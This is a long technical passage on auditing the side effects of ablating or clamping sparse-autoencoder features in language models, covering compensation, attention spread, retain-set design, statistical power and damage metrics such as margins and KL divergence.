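An unusual combination of feature values can take the network out of its normal range even when each value is within its own observed range. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations out of SAE features and found that the model responded to them differently than to real ones. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found departures from the normal range across many editing methods. Some are harmless, but others activate pathways that are dormant in normal use and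 can even produce the result a researcher expected for the wrong reason.

A researcher can test whether damage comes from the size of an edit or its direction by distorting the activation equally in random directions. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* does this in a small Qwen model, where the average activation on the test prompts has a length of about 1,577. One condition pushed three features by −500 each, and another pushed a single random direction by −1,000. Both made the activations about 1.5 times as long and turned them by about 50 degrees. The feature edit reduced 7 of 72 answers to placeholder text, such as a recipe outline with no ingredients. Random edits did this in only 6 of 2,400 answers, so the size of the edit can't explain the placeholder text. But random edits also reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third. An edit this large does some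 harm in any direction, so an auditor should subtract that harm before attributing the rest to the feature.

Pushing any one of the three features by −500 left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact. *Steering grids* concludes that the features can substitute for one another and that the model needs at least some of them. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the joint push was almost twice as large as each single push and added the same vector at every token, including tokens where the features may have been inactive. Zero-ablating all three features together would test this more directly.

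### Spread through attention

Attention heads are the parts of a language model that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Hydra Effect* that a change at one token can affect another only through at least one attention head. The effect can only travel forwards, because heads in these models cannot read later tokens.

Suppose an edit lowers a feature by 10 on the word "virus", and the text then moves on to a bus timetable. If an attention head at the word "timetable" takes 30% of its input from "virus" and copies the feature's direction unchanged, the activation at "timetable" shifts by −3 along that direction, even though the feature was inactive there. The edit can also change which earlier tokens a head attends to. A retain set of short, separate questions that never mention the target would miss both effects.

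The layer of the edit matters for the same reason. In the spelling task, Chanin and colleagues found that by around layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, attention has moved the information about the first letter from the word's position to the position where the model will answer. Ablating a feature at the word's position after that layer has no effect on the answer. A researcher who tested only those later layers could wrongly conclude that the model never used the feature for spelling.

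To check whether the damage spread through attention, one can keep the edit but restore the original outputs of the attention heads at later tokens. If performance on the retained task recovers, the damage depended on attention.

### Compensation

A retained task that uses the feature may also look unharmed, because other parts of the network make up for the loss. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that asked for facts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on unrelated prompts and measured the score of the model's preferred answer. The score often fell by less than the layer had directly contributed. A later attention layer contributed more than before, and later MLP layers, which process each token separately, reduced the score less than they normally did. In the middle layers, these two changes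 together restored about 70% of the loss. The model was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected was responsible for this effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour on ordinary text when they removed single attention heads. They measured it by comparing a head's direct contribution to the correct token's score with how far that score fell when they removed the head. If a head adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for 0.3.

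One mechanism Rushing and Nanda describe is a later component that partly cancels an earlier one. Suppose the earlier component adds x to a score and the later one responds by adding −0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. Removing the earlier component also removes the response, so the score falls by only 0.3x. Another mechanism is normalisation. The model rescales its activation to a standard size before producing an answer, so when an ablation makes the activation smaller, the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. By their approximate estimate, this made up for 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. Compensation varied greatly from token to token, and in some cases it exceeded the loss, so removing the head improved the prediction.

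*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single ablation can miss. Three main attention heads help GPT-2 small with the name-completion task described earlier. Removing all three lowered the correct name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together. When the three main heads were removed and the backups were held at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups were doing part of the task.

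Gong and colleagues also proved that this problem can defeat any test of one component at a time. In the intact network, a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and an ablation effect of zero. They differ only once the main component is removed. Gong and colleagues' method therefore measures each candidate's ablation effect with the main components present and with them removed, and checks whether the effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.941 at identifying the known backup heads, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact network.

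Researchers still dispute whether backups switch on. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the compensating parts oppose the removed signal all along, and that ablation only releases them. The researchers asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons step by step from their value on a true statement to their value on a false one, or the reverse. The contributions of other components changed roughly in a straight line, whereas the contribution of a component that switched on only after a loss would have stayed flat and then risen. Of the 81 components that the neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those worked against the neurons. The evidence comes from this one task and from the name circuit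 in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads the researchers could test followed the same pattern.

Their work also explains why different ablations can give different amounts of compensation. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one. Swapping the values moves it by 2, while zero ablation moves it by 6, well outside the range that distinguishes the two statements. The same procedure can also change some neurons far more than others.

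Under either account, a network may use a feature even if removing it has only a small measured effect. The studies removed layers, heads and neurons rather than SAE features, so it remains uncertain how strongly features compensate for one another. An auditor can check for compensation by removing related features together and by repeating the retained tasks after each additional edit.

### What a better dictionary could fix

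Absorption is the most promising case, because the SAE creates it. A dictionary with separate features for "short" and "starts with S" would let a researcher remove one without the other. Making the SAE larger or changing how many features it uses at once is unlikely to be enough, since Chanin and colleagues found that neither eliminated absorption.

Overlap is only partly fixable. *ReSAE* (2026) subtracts a linearly predictable part of the activations before training its SAEs. The resulting dictionaries have less redundant directions but explain less of the variance. Less redundant directions should reduce the damage from a badly chosen direction, but they can't remove the overlap in the network itself, which Shi and colleagues show is unavoidable when features outnumber dimensions. Duan found that side effects remained predictable from a feature's statistics when the dictionary for Llama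 3.1 8B grew from about 32,000 to 128,000 features.

There may also be no single correct dictionary of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some added information that the smaller SAE lacked, but others duplicated or combined features it already had. A larger dictionary can therefore divide the same activations differently without getting closer to a unique set of features.

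If two tasks depend on the same information, removing it will harm both, and no dictionary can prevent that. A more accurate dictionary might show, though, that a feature the tasks seemed to share was really two. Attention and compensation are also properties of the network, so they would remain whatever dictionary the researcher used. A better dictionary could help indirectly with abnormal activations. If one feature captured all of a property, setting it to zero might be enough, and researchers would have less need for large negative clamps.

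## Choosing the retained tasks and running the audit

Removing a feature can damage other tasks in many ways, so an auditor has to choose the retained tests without knowing where the damage will appear. The tests should cover the tasks most likely to be damaged and some that nobody expects to be.

### The steps of an audit

1. Fix the edit, including its features, formula, layers, token positions and strength. Clamping a feature to −20 and clamping it to −100 are different edits and need separate results.
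2. Choose retained tests that include tasks close to the target, tasks far from it, and ordinary text.
3. Divide the data. Use one part to select the features and the strength, and keep the other for the final test.
4. Run the original model on every test and save its answer to each question, not only the total score.
5. Set the largest acceptable loss on each test.
6. Make the edit and repeat the tests with the same prompts and scoring.
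7. Repeat them with matched controls, which are edits to other features with the same number, firing frequency and strength.
8. Vary the strength, and report the worst task as well as the mean.

Ordinary text is useful because the auditor doesn't have to guess which subjects the removal will harm. The usual measure is the added loss, or how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token.

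Running the original model twice is worthwhile because the same model can give different answers on different hardware or in different batches, even at settings that should remove all randomness (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026, *When LLMs get significantly worse*). If an answer that changed after the edit also changes between two runs of the original model, the edit may not be the cause.

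### An early case

The 2024 study by Farrell and colleagues, the source of the earlier clamping example, was an early attempt at most of these steps. Their forget test was WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. They edited Gemma 2 2B and its predecessor, Gemma 2B. Gemma 2B answered 44% of the questions correctly, but guessing would give about 25%. To exclude lucky guesses, they asked each question with its four options in all 24 orders and kept only the questions that each model answered correctly every time. This left 172 questions for Gemma 2B and 522 for Gemma 2 2B.

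The retained questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. Farrell and colleagues picked subjects at random from those unrelated to biology and dropped any on which the model did poorly, which left high-school US history, high-school geography, college computer science and human aging. The same 24-order filter left 97 questions for Gemma 2B and 300 for Gemma 2 2B. They also measured the added loss on 50,000 tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

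They measured how often each feature fired on papers about dangerous biology and on Wikipedia articles. They discarded any feature active on more than about 1% of the Wikipedia tokens, ranked the rest by how often they fired on the biology papers, and selected the top 10, 20 or 50.

Their single-feature example used a question about antibiotic resistance in bats and a feature that responds to text about natural selection and mutation. Zero ablation did almost nothing, while a clamp near −20 made the model choose a wrong answer. Clamps down to −30 did not harm any answers on the retained MMLU questions. Strengthening the clamp beyond −20 barely changed the model's answer to the bat question, but the added loss on web text, while still small, rose by several orders of magnitude. Without trying several strengths, a researcher could easily pick a clamp that does extra damage for no benefit.

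The clamp worked in 19 of the 24 answer orders, and for other features and questions the number ranged from 2 to 24. A model that has really lost the knowledge should be right in no more than about 6 orders, so testing a single order can make an edit look more complete than it is.

Farrell and colleagues then clamped several features at once in Gemma 2 2B and compared this with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model's weights to disrupt its activations on hazardous text while preserving them on other text. For similar amounts of forgetting, clamping damaged the MMLU answers more than RMU did but added less loss on OpenWebText. Overall, they judged the side effects of clamping to be similar to or larger than those of RMU.

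The methods therefore ranked in opposite orders on the two retained tests. One possible reason is that the selection step had filtered out features common in Wikipedia prose, but not those that respond to the format of exam questions. A separate selection method required filtering out features related to multiple choice. An audit that used only web text would have missed this damage.

### Near neighbours

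The main weakness of this design is that history and geography questions barely test whether the model still knows harmless biology. An edit could remove most of the biology a medical student needs and still pass the audit. Human aging is the only retained subject that touches on biology, and all the errors on retained tasks in Muhamed and colleagues' test of this method were in that subject.

RMU looks considerably worse when tested on subjects closer to the removed knowledge. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) measured retention on high-school and college biology as well as on the whole of MMLU. In Llama 3.1 8B, RMU lowered the MMLU score by only 1.7 points, from 61.2% to 59.5%, but it lowered biology by 9.1 points, from 76.8% to 67.8%. In Gemma 2 2B, it lowered MMLU by 3.5 points and biology by 6.5. RMU had served as the benchmark for low damage, but the earlier test left out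 biology, where much of the damage occurred.

A retain set closer to the removed subject can also help when selecting features. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) selected features by comparing text on dangerous biology with text on harmless biology instead of Wikipedia. They discarded features active on more than 0.01% of the harmless tokens, which should spare features for general biology. But they still measured retention on the same four distant subjects, so their score doesn't show whether the new selection protected biology. Accuracy on those subjects fell from 57.1% to 55.2% with one version of the clamp and to 53.5% with another. They also acknowledge that their comparison probably favors their method on subjects close to biology, because they trained the competing RMU models with Wikipedia text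 as the retain set.

More recent work grades retained questions by their distance from the target. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a test called SUITE, which has 16 levels of closeness to the target and also includes questions that share only its wording or vocabulary. The table shows what happened when they tried to remove knowledge of the 1986 Challenger disaster from Llama 3.2 3B with a fine-tuning method called NPO.

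| Kind of retained question | Example | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other facts about the same thing | The year of the shuttle Challenger's first flight | 44% | 16% |
| Closely related topics | Facts about the Columbia disaster | 36% | 21% |
| Similar wording | How many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres | 36% | 26% |
| Shared word | The depth of Challenger Deep, an ocean trench | 70% | 58% |
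| General knowledge | The year of Julius Caesar's assassination | 86% | 85% |

Testing only general knowledge would have shown almost no damage. Peleg and colleagues saw the same pattern after they added examples of all these kinds to the training data and removed four topics in turn. Across five methods, MMLU accuracy stayed between 57.2% and 58.9%, compared with the original 58.0%, while accuracy on the closest questions fell from 44.0% to between 17.3% and 38.7%. They kept the five most distant levels out of training to test whether protection extended beyond the topics used in training.

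Questions worded like those about the target belong among the retained tasks, because an edit may affect the form of a question rather than its subject. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which performance fell most on questions with similar syntax. The paper also separates direct neighbours, such as facts about Florence when the target is a person born there, from indirect neighbours that share only a context.

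There is a mathematical reason to expect damage near the target. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, analyse a linear regression model that forgets one example by gradient ascent, meaning that it trains to increase its error on that example. Let x_f be the forgotten example and x_q a retained one. Compared with a model retrained without x_f, the extra squared error on x_q is approximately

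C(x_q·x_f)²

where C does not depend on x_q. For examples of length one, a retained example with a dot product of 0.8 suffers 16 times as much extra error as one with a dot product of 0.2. They saw a related pattern in a digit classifier that had unlearned the digit 9. Accuracy fell most on the digits whose activations were closest to those of 9.

Researchers have measured closeness by category and by activations. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) removed aquarium fish from an image classifier, treating the other four fish classes as adjacent and the remaining 95 classes as remote. Several methods lost noticeably more accuracy on the adjacent classes than on the remote ones. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) ranked retained test images by how close their activations were to the average for the forgotten class. Several methods with high overall accuracy did much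 worse on the closest images. In language models, *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that answers also changed more on retained examples whose activations were closer to the forget set.

These studies changed the models' weights, so they don't establish how strongly the pattern holds for feature edits. The straight-line estimate in the previous section gives some reason to expect it there too. But tasks with similar activations don't always have similar subjects. Removing the tower feature damaged recognition of petrol pumps, which few people would think of as related to churches. An auditor can look for such cases by recording which tasks in a large pool make the selected features fire, then adding those tasks to the test. The test still needs a random sample of distant tasks, because attention can carry damage to places where the features never fire.

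### The 24-order filter

Filtering by answer order makes sense for the forget test, where a researcher needs evidence that the model knew the answer before the edit. But it doesn't guarantee that the model used biology to answer. Gemma 2B passed the filter on 172 questions. When Farrell and colleagues removed the question and showed only the options, it still chose the right option in every order for 39 of them. The longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP-Bio questions, and "All of the above" is usually correct when it appears. An edit could remove the relevant biology without changing the model's answers to questions it can answer from the options alone.

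The filter has a more serious drawback for the retained test. When the model answers a question correctly in all 24 orders, the correct answer probably has a large lead. Like class C in the toy classifier, that answer can lose a lot of evidence and still be the model's choice. The filter removes the questions on which the model is less certain, which would reveal smaller damage.

Kübler and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. They show that a question on which both models agree adds no power to a test for a drop in accuracy, and they advise removing questions whose results are unlikely to change. This cut another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, by almost half while keeping most of the questions whose results changed. For an audit, the safest course is to score all the retained questions and report the filtered ones separately.

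The filter also makes scores from different studies hard to compare. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns against pooling accuracy on filtered questions with accuracy on a full benchmark. For example, Muhamed and colleagues report 59.2% accuracy for the clamping method on 522 questions that the original model always answered correctly. Khoriaty and colleagues report 27.2% for their own clamp on all 1,273 questions, where the original model scored 58.6%.

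### Separating selection from testing

A researcher who uses the retained questions to choose an edit can't use the same questions as evidence that the edit is safe. Farrell and colleagues faced this problem with their second method of selecting features. For each biology question, they estimated which features contributed most to the correct answer, clamped the top 20 to −20 one at a time, and checked whether the answer changed. They then discarded features that caused too many errors on unrelated MMLU questions, with the limit usually between 0 and 3 out of 300. The remaining features were bound to look harmless on those questions, so in some runs the researchers selected features on one part of the data and tested them on another.

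Later work didn't always keep this separation. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, turned the main clamping procedure into a benchmark with the same four subjects and the same filter. It tries many settings, keeps those that score above 99% on the MMLU questions, and reports the lowest WMDP-Bio accuracy among them. The more settings it tries, the more likely it is that one passes partly by luck. The result is useful for comparing autoencoders, but the winning setting needs a fresh test before anyone relies on its retention score.

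Ashuach and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting both the hazardous questions and the biology questions in half. They compared 200 settings per method on one half and reported the results on the other. Splitting by question is enough to guard against settings that scored well by chance, but it doesn't show whether the edit is safe on other subjects. To test that, auditors should also leave some of the retained subjects out when choosing settings.

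### Controls and strength

A large edit does some harm in any direction, so a drop in performance on the target doesn't prove that the selected features were the right ones. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, tested for this in LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes by filling in masked text rather than one token at a time. They trained the model to shrink its activations along the directions of 64 selected SAE features in each of three layers. As a control, they did the same with 64 random directions per layer. The target was a set of questions about hazardous cybersecurity, and the retained test was MMLU.

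| Strength | Target, selected | Target, random | MMLU, selected | MMLU, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 43.0% | 43.0% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| 0.025 | 38.0% | 38.1% | 63.3% | 64.0% |
| 0.05 | 34.2% | 36.6% | 62.7% | 63.4% |
| 0.1 | 33.8% | 35.4% | 62.1% | 62.7% |
| 0.2 | 26.8% | 32.4% | 60.3% | 62.2% |
| 0.4 | 25.4% | 25.9% | 54.1% | 58.2% |

At a strength of 0.2, the selected directions lowered the target score by 16.2 points, but random directions lowered it by 10.7, so only the remaining 5.5 points are evidence that the selection mattered. Random features from the same SAE came even closer to matching the selected directions, with a target score of 30.2%. Doubling the strength to 0.4 lowered the MMLU score by 6.2 points but the target score by only another 1.5, because the target score was already near the 25% expected from guessing.

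The multiple-choice scores also did not show that the model had mostly stopped producing written answers. When Seo and Kim asked it to write its answers at a strength of 0.2, it returned nothing for 91 of 100 target questions with the selected directions and for 90 with random ones. RMU caused a milder failure in Farrell and colleagues' study, raising the share of questions on which Gemma 2B chose option A from 25% to 62%. An audit should therefore include some written answers and check how often the model picks each option.

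Farrell and colleagues also ran a control to separate the effect of where an edit acts from the effect of what it adds. Whenever one of their selected features fired, they clamped a random feature instead. In Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less of the target knowledge and raised the loss on web text more, so the selected directions mattered. In the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well. The edit to that model may have succeeded just by disrupting the activations wherever the selected features detected biology.

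Controls need to match the edit in firing frequency as well as strength. Most features in a large dictionary are inactive on most text, so if an edit acts only where its features fire, a control made of randomly drawn features may do almost nothing, making the selected features look more important than they are. Edits of equal strength can also affect the target differently, so it helps to compare them at strengths that reduce the target score equally. Seo and Kim tried something similar, using 1,029 separate questions to choose strengths that would lower each method's MMLU score by two points. The methods missed this goal, so Seo and Kim reported the results as unmatched.

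### How many questions are enough

Suppose an edited model makes no errors on n retained questions that the original model answered correctly. If the true loss rate on similar questions is p, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A perfect score on Gemma 2B's 97 retained questions gives a 95% upper limit of 3.0%, so the model could still have lost up to about one similar answer in 33. With 300 questions, the limit is 1.0%. The calculation assumes that the questions are independent random samples from a larger set. It does not cover subjects outside that set or the less certain questions that the filter removed.

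The limits are much weaker for individual subjects. Muhamed and colleagues had 305 retained questions, but their scores imply that only nine were about computer science, since a single error lowered one method's score in that subject to 88.9%. A perfect score on nine questions is consistent with a true loss rate of up to 28%. Three errors on the 85 human aging questions are consistent with a rate of up to about 9%. Three errors across all 305 questions are still consistent with a rate of up to 2.5%, so an observed score of 99% doesn't establish that the true loss is at most 1%.

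On unfiltered questions, some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Let b and c be the numbers of these changes, respectively. McNemar's test, which Kübler and colleagues use, gives the probability of a b at least this large if each change were equally likely to go either way. Suppose b is 12 and c is 6 on a test of 300 questions. Accuracy has fallen by 2 percentage points, but a harmless edit would produce at least 12 losses among 18 changes about 12% of the time, so the drop is not significant at the usual 5% level.

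The edit may still be unsafe, because the one-sided 95% limit for the same result allows a true drop of about 4.3 points. A smaller test is even more likely to miss a real drop. For example, four losses and one gain on 30 questions lower accuracy by 10 points, but the drop is not statistically significant.

With a bound set in advance, an edit passes only if the audit shows that the loss is acceptably small. If the auditor accepts a loss of up to 2 points, the upper limit of the measured loss must be below 2. The example with 300 questions would fail. Under this rule, a test that is too small makes an edit harder to pass rather than easier. The auditor has to set the bound before seeing the results, because otherwise they may be tempted to choose one that the edit happens to meet.

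Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found that researchers rarely do this for compressed models, where the same question arises. None of the 16 claims of equivalence that Singh audited had declared a bound in advance. Singh also gives a formula for the number of questions needed when the edit has no true effect on overall accuracy. If d is the share of questions whose result changes in either direction, and m is the acceptable loss, then

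n = (1.645 + 0.842)² d/m²

This gives an 80% chance of passing a harmless edit when the auditor only cares about losses. Singh applies it to differences in either direction, which takes about 40% more questions for the same 80% chance. In compressed models, d on MMLU was typically 0.14, so it takes 2,164 questions to show that the loss is below 2 points, and four times as many to show that it is below 1 point. By the same formula, the 725 questions in the four subjects that Khoriaty and colleagues used are enough to show that the loss is below about 3.5 points, and the 100 on computer science are enough to show that it is below about 9. A feature edit may change fewer answers than compression does, so an auditor should estimate d from a trial run.

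The share d is worth reporting even when accuracy hasn't changed. Singh found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, and in 128 of them the two models got different questions right. In a retain-set audit, each new error is a change in retained behaviour, even if a new correct answer offsets it in the overall accuracy.

Reporting the worst task requires larger tests too. With 20 unaffected tasks and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, at least one would appear damaged 64% of the time if the results were independent. An auditor can compare the worst result with the worst result under each matched control, much as Zhou and colleagues did with rotated directions, or use a stricter limit for each task. To show with 95% confidence that the loss rate is below 1% on all four subjects in a set, the auditor would need about 440 questions per subject with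 no losses, compared with about 300 for a single subject.

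## Measuring collateral damage

After running the retained tests, an auditor has to summarize thousands of answers and probabilities in a few numbers, and the choice of numbers can change the audit's conclusion. Averaging across tasks can hide severe damage to one of them, and accuracy can stay the same even when the model assigns much lower probabilities to its answers.

### The task-by-edit matrix

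The fullest summary of accuracy is a table with one row for each edit and one column for each task. Each entry is the original model's accuracy on the task minus the edited model's, in percentage points. In this invented example, edits A, B and C are meant to remove the ability to do tasks A, B and C, respectively.

| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 60 | 4 | 1 |
| Edit B | 55 | 20 | 2 |
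| Edit C | 3 | 2 | 40 |

Each row shows what else an edit harms. Edit A lowers accuracy on its target by 60 points and on the retained tasks by only 4 and 1. Edit C is similarly narrow. Edit B is not narrow, because it lowers accuracy by 20 points on its own target and by 55 on task A.

Reading down a column shows whether a task loses more points under its own edit than under the others. Task B does, losing 20 points under edit B, 4 under edit A and 2 under edit C. Edit B may well have removed features that task B depends on, but those features matter even more to task A, which an auditor who checked only task B's column would miss.

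Comparing edits within a column is fair only if they are similarly strong. Edit B may harm task A almost as much as edit A does because the two edits remove related features, or because edit B is very strong. Comparing tasks within a row avoids this problem, since every entry comes from the same edit, but accuracy can fall further on some tasks than on others. If task B is a four-option test with an original accuracy of 45%, a 20-point drop leaves it at the 25% expected from guessing, so edit B could have completely removed the network's ability to do the task. The auditor should report the original accuracy next to each drop.

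### Means, ratios and differences

Several common measures summarise a row of the matrix in one number. In the table below, the ratio is the drop on the target divided by the mean drop on the retained tasks, and the difference is the drop on the target minus that mean.

| Edit | Target drop | Mean retained drop | Worst retained drop | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 2.5 | 4 | 24 | 57.5 |
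| B | 20 | 28.5 | 55 | 0.7 | −8.5 |
| C | 40 | 2.5 | 3 | 16 | 37.5 |

The mean depends heavily on which tasks the auditor includes. Adding ten unaffected tasks would lower edit B's mean drop on retained tasks from 28.5 points to about 4.8, while the worst drop would stay at 55.

A ratio ignores the size of the effect. An edit that lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on its target and 0.1 on everything else would have the same ratio as edit A, although it would leave the target ability almost intact. Ratios are also unstable when the retained drop is close to zero, because a few changed answers can then double or halve them.

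Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, used a ratio to study Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in about 30 million single cells. It reads a cell as a list of genes, much as a language model reads a list of tokens. Kendiukhov took 50 SAE features that matched known biological functions, zeroed each one separately in 200 cells, and measured how the model's output scores changed:

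specificity = |change at genes with the matching function| / |change at all other genes|

The median ratio was 2.36, so for a typical feature the change at other genes was about 42% as large as the change at the target genes. Thirty of the 50 features had a ratio above 2, and six were above 10.

Other ways of averaging the same data make the features look far more specific. The mean ratio was 8.98, because a few features had very high ratios, including one of 114.5. Dividing the average change at the target genes, −0.116, by the average change elsewhere, −0.005, gives about 23. The median is the best guide to a typical feature, but even it may be partly a result of the test's design. Kendiukhov derived each feature's function from the genes on which it was most active. Zero ablation has no direct effect where a feature is inactive, so the target genes were likely to change more.

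In scGPT, a second model of single cells, the median across 50 features was 0.98 and none exceeded 2, which would mean that removing a feature typically disturbed unrelated genes about as much as related ones. This is weak evidence about scGPT's features because Kendiukhov no longer had the original expression values for this test and gave every gene a value of 1.0. For the same reason, the result doesn't support a ranking of the two models.

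### Damage that accuracy hides

Edit B lowers accuracy on task C by only 2 points, but the model may now favor the remaining correct answers by a smaller margin. Suppose the model assigns these probabilities to the three possible answers to one question from task C.

| Answer | Before edit B | After edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| First wrong answer | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Second wrong answer | 0.10 | 0.30 |

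The correct answer is still the most probable, so this question adds nothing to the accuracy drop. But its margin, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the most probable wrong answer, has fallen from ln(0.80/0.10) = 2.08 to ln(0.40/0.30) = 0.29. A second edit or a slightly different wording could now change the answer. If the model samples its answers from these probabilities, as chatbots often do, it will already be right only 40% of the time instead of 80%.

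Accuracy changes only when a margin crosses zero. If the margins on a test are spread evenly between 0 and 10, an edit that lowers all of them by 0.5 reduces accuracy by 5 points. If they all lie between 3 and 10, the same edit does not change accuracy. The 24-order filter tends to produce a test with no margins near zero, like the second example.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) uses the margin because it can detect components that help consistently but don't decide the answer. On the name-completion task described earlier, GPT-2 small's average margin was about 3.3, which makes the right name about 27 times as probable as the other. An edit that halved every margin would weaken the model's preference for the right name without changing any of its answers.

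An average margin can hide damage too, because a few questions with very large margins may dominate it. Also reporting how many questions have margins close to zero helps. Computing a margin requires a known correct answer and a known rival, which ordinary text doesn't provide.

### Added loss and KL divergence

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next. The added loss is the edited model's loss minus the original's. If the correct answer in the example counts as the next token, the added loss is

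−ln 0.40 − (−ln 0.80) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Added loss can be measured on any text, but improvements on some tokens often cancel damage on others. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) removed single SAE features from language models and found that in 46% of measurements, the token that had been most probable became even more probable. Averaging over ordinary text also hides damage to rare skills. If a skill matters for one token in a thousand, an added loss of 2 on those tokens raises the average by only 0.002.

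Added loss also doesn't measure how the edit redistributes probability among tokens other than the actual next one. Suppose the actual next token keeps a probability of 0.5, while two others swap their probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. The model's predictions have changed, but the added loss is zero.

KL divergence compares the full set of probabilities. If p(x) is the original model's probability for token x, and q(x) is the edited model's, then

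KL(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

The KL divergence is 0.8 ln 2 + 2 × 0.1 ln(1/3) ≈ 0.33 for the question from task C, and about 0.42 in the example with no added loss. KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise, so changes on different tokens can't cancel out. It equals the average added loss on tokens drawn from the original model's predictions.

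KL divergence counts every change, including improvements and harmless choices between synonyms, so two edits with the same KL divergence can affect a user very differently. An auditor also has to state which model comes first, because swapping them changes the result for the task C question from 0.33 to 0.38.

KL divergence can reveal small changes that don't affect the chosen token. In Noël's experiments, removing a feature changed the most probable next token in only 1.7% to 11% of measurements. A count of changed tokens would miss any effect in the rest, even if the probabilities had changed a lot.

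### Where to measure

KL divergence has a value at every token, so researchers have to choose which tokens to use. When ablating one feature, they usually choose the token where the feature is most active. Noël points out that this token depends on the SAE. If similar features in two SAEs are most active on different tokens, the researcher is comparing different places in the text as well as different SAEs.

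To measure this effect, Noël trained six SAEs on Gemma 2 2B from the same starting point, varying one training choice at a time, so that each numbered feature began as the same direction in all six. Two of these SAEs selected the same token for a given feature only 13.9% of the time, compared with 3.5% for random selection among the tokens where the feature was active.

Noël then calculated how much of the variation in KL divergence came from differences between the SAEs on particular features. The share fell from 7.6% when each SAE used its own preferred tokens to 0.0%, meaning too small to detect, when all six used the same tokens. In Gemma 3 1B, a newer and smaller model, it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%. A different rule for choosing the shared tokens gave 6.3% in that model, so part of the improvement depended on the rule. These results cover only features that were active on the same tokens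 in all six SAEs, and both models belong to the same family.

A retain-set audit should therefore compare all edits on the same text, and the auditor should choose that text without looking at where the edited features are most active. Averaging over every token avoids having to choose text but dilutes rare effects, as it does with added loss. Reporting a second average, over only the tokens where the feature is active, helps show these effects.

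Measuring only where the feature is active would also miss damage that attention carries to later tokens. Noël measured KL divergence at the edited token and three tokens later. For edits at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the later value was 38% of the earlier one. At layer 24, near the end of the network, it was 2%. Edits to early layers therefore need especially careful testing on later tokens.

### Dividing by the size of the edit

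Removing a strongly active feature changes the network's activations more than removing a weakly active one. Some researchers therefore divide the KL divergence by the size of the edit, which for zero ablation is the feature's activation.

Dividing by edit size can reverse a result. Noël compared the most rarely active tenth of an SAE's features with features of similar frequency in an untrained SAE. Measured by KL divergence alone, the trained SAE's features had about 0.68 times the effect of the untrained ones. After dividing by the size of each edit, the same features had about 1.69 times the effect. Both differences were statistically significant. The typical edit was also about four times as large for the most frequently active tenth of features as for the rarest tenth, so a direct comparison of their effects partly reflects edit size.

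The undivided value matters most for auditing a particular edit because it measures the change that users of the model will experience. Dividing by size is more useful for comparing how sensitive the model is to two directions.

Dividing KL divergence by the size of the edit doesn't fully remove the effect of size, because for small edits KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the size. If the model is equally sensitive to two directions and the edit along one is three times as large, that edit's KL divergence will be about nine times as large before the division and about three times as large after it. Testing both edits at the same size avoids this problem.

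### Removing gender from a profession classifier

SHIFT, a method introduced by Marks and colleagues, was an early test of whether removing SAE features could remove one kind of information while leaving another intact. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to distinguish professors from nurses using short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could use either profession or gender.

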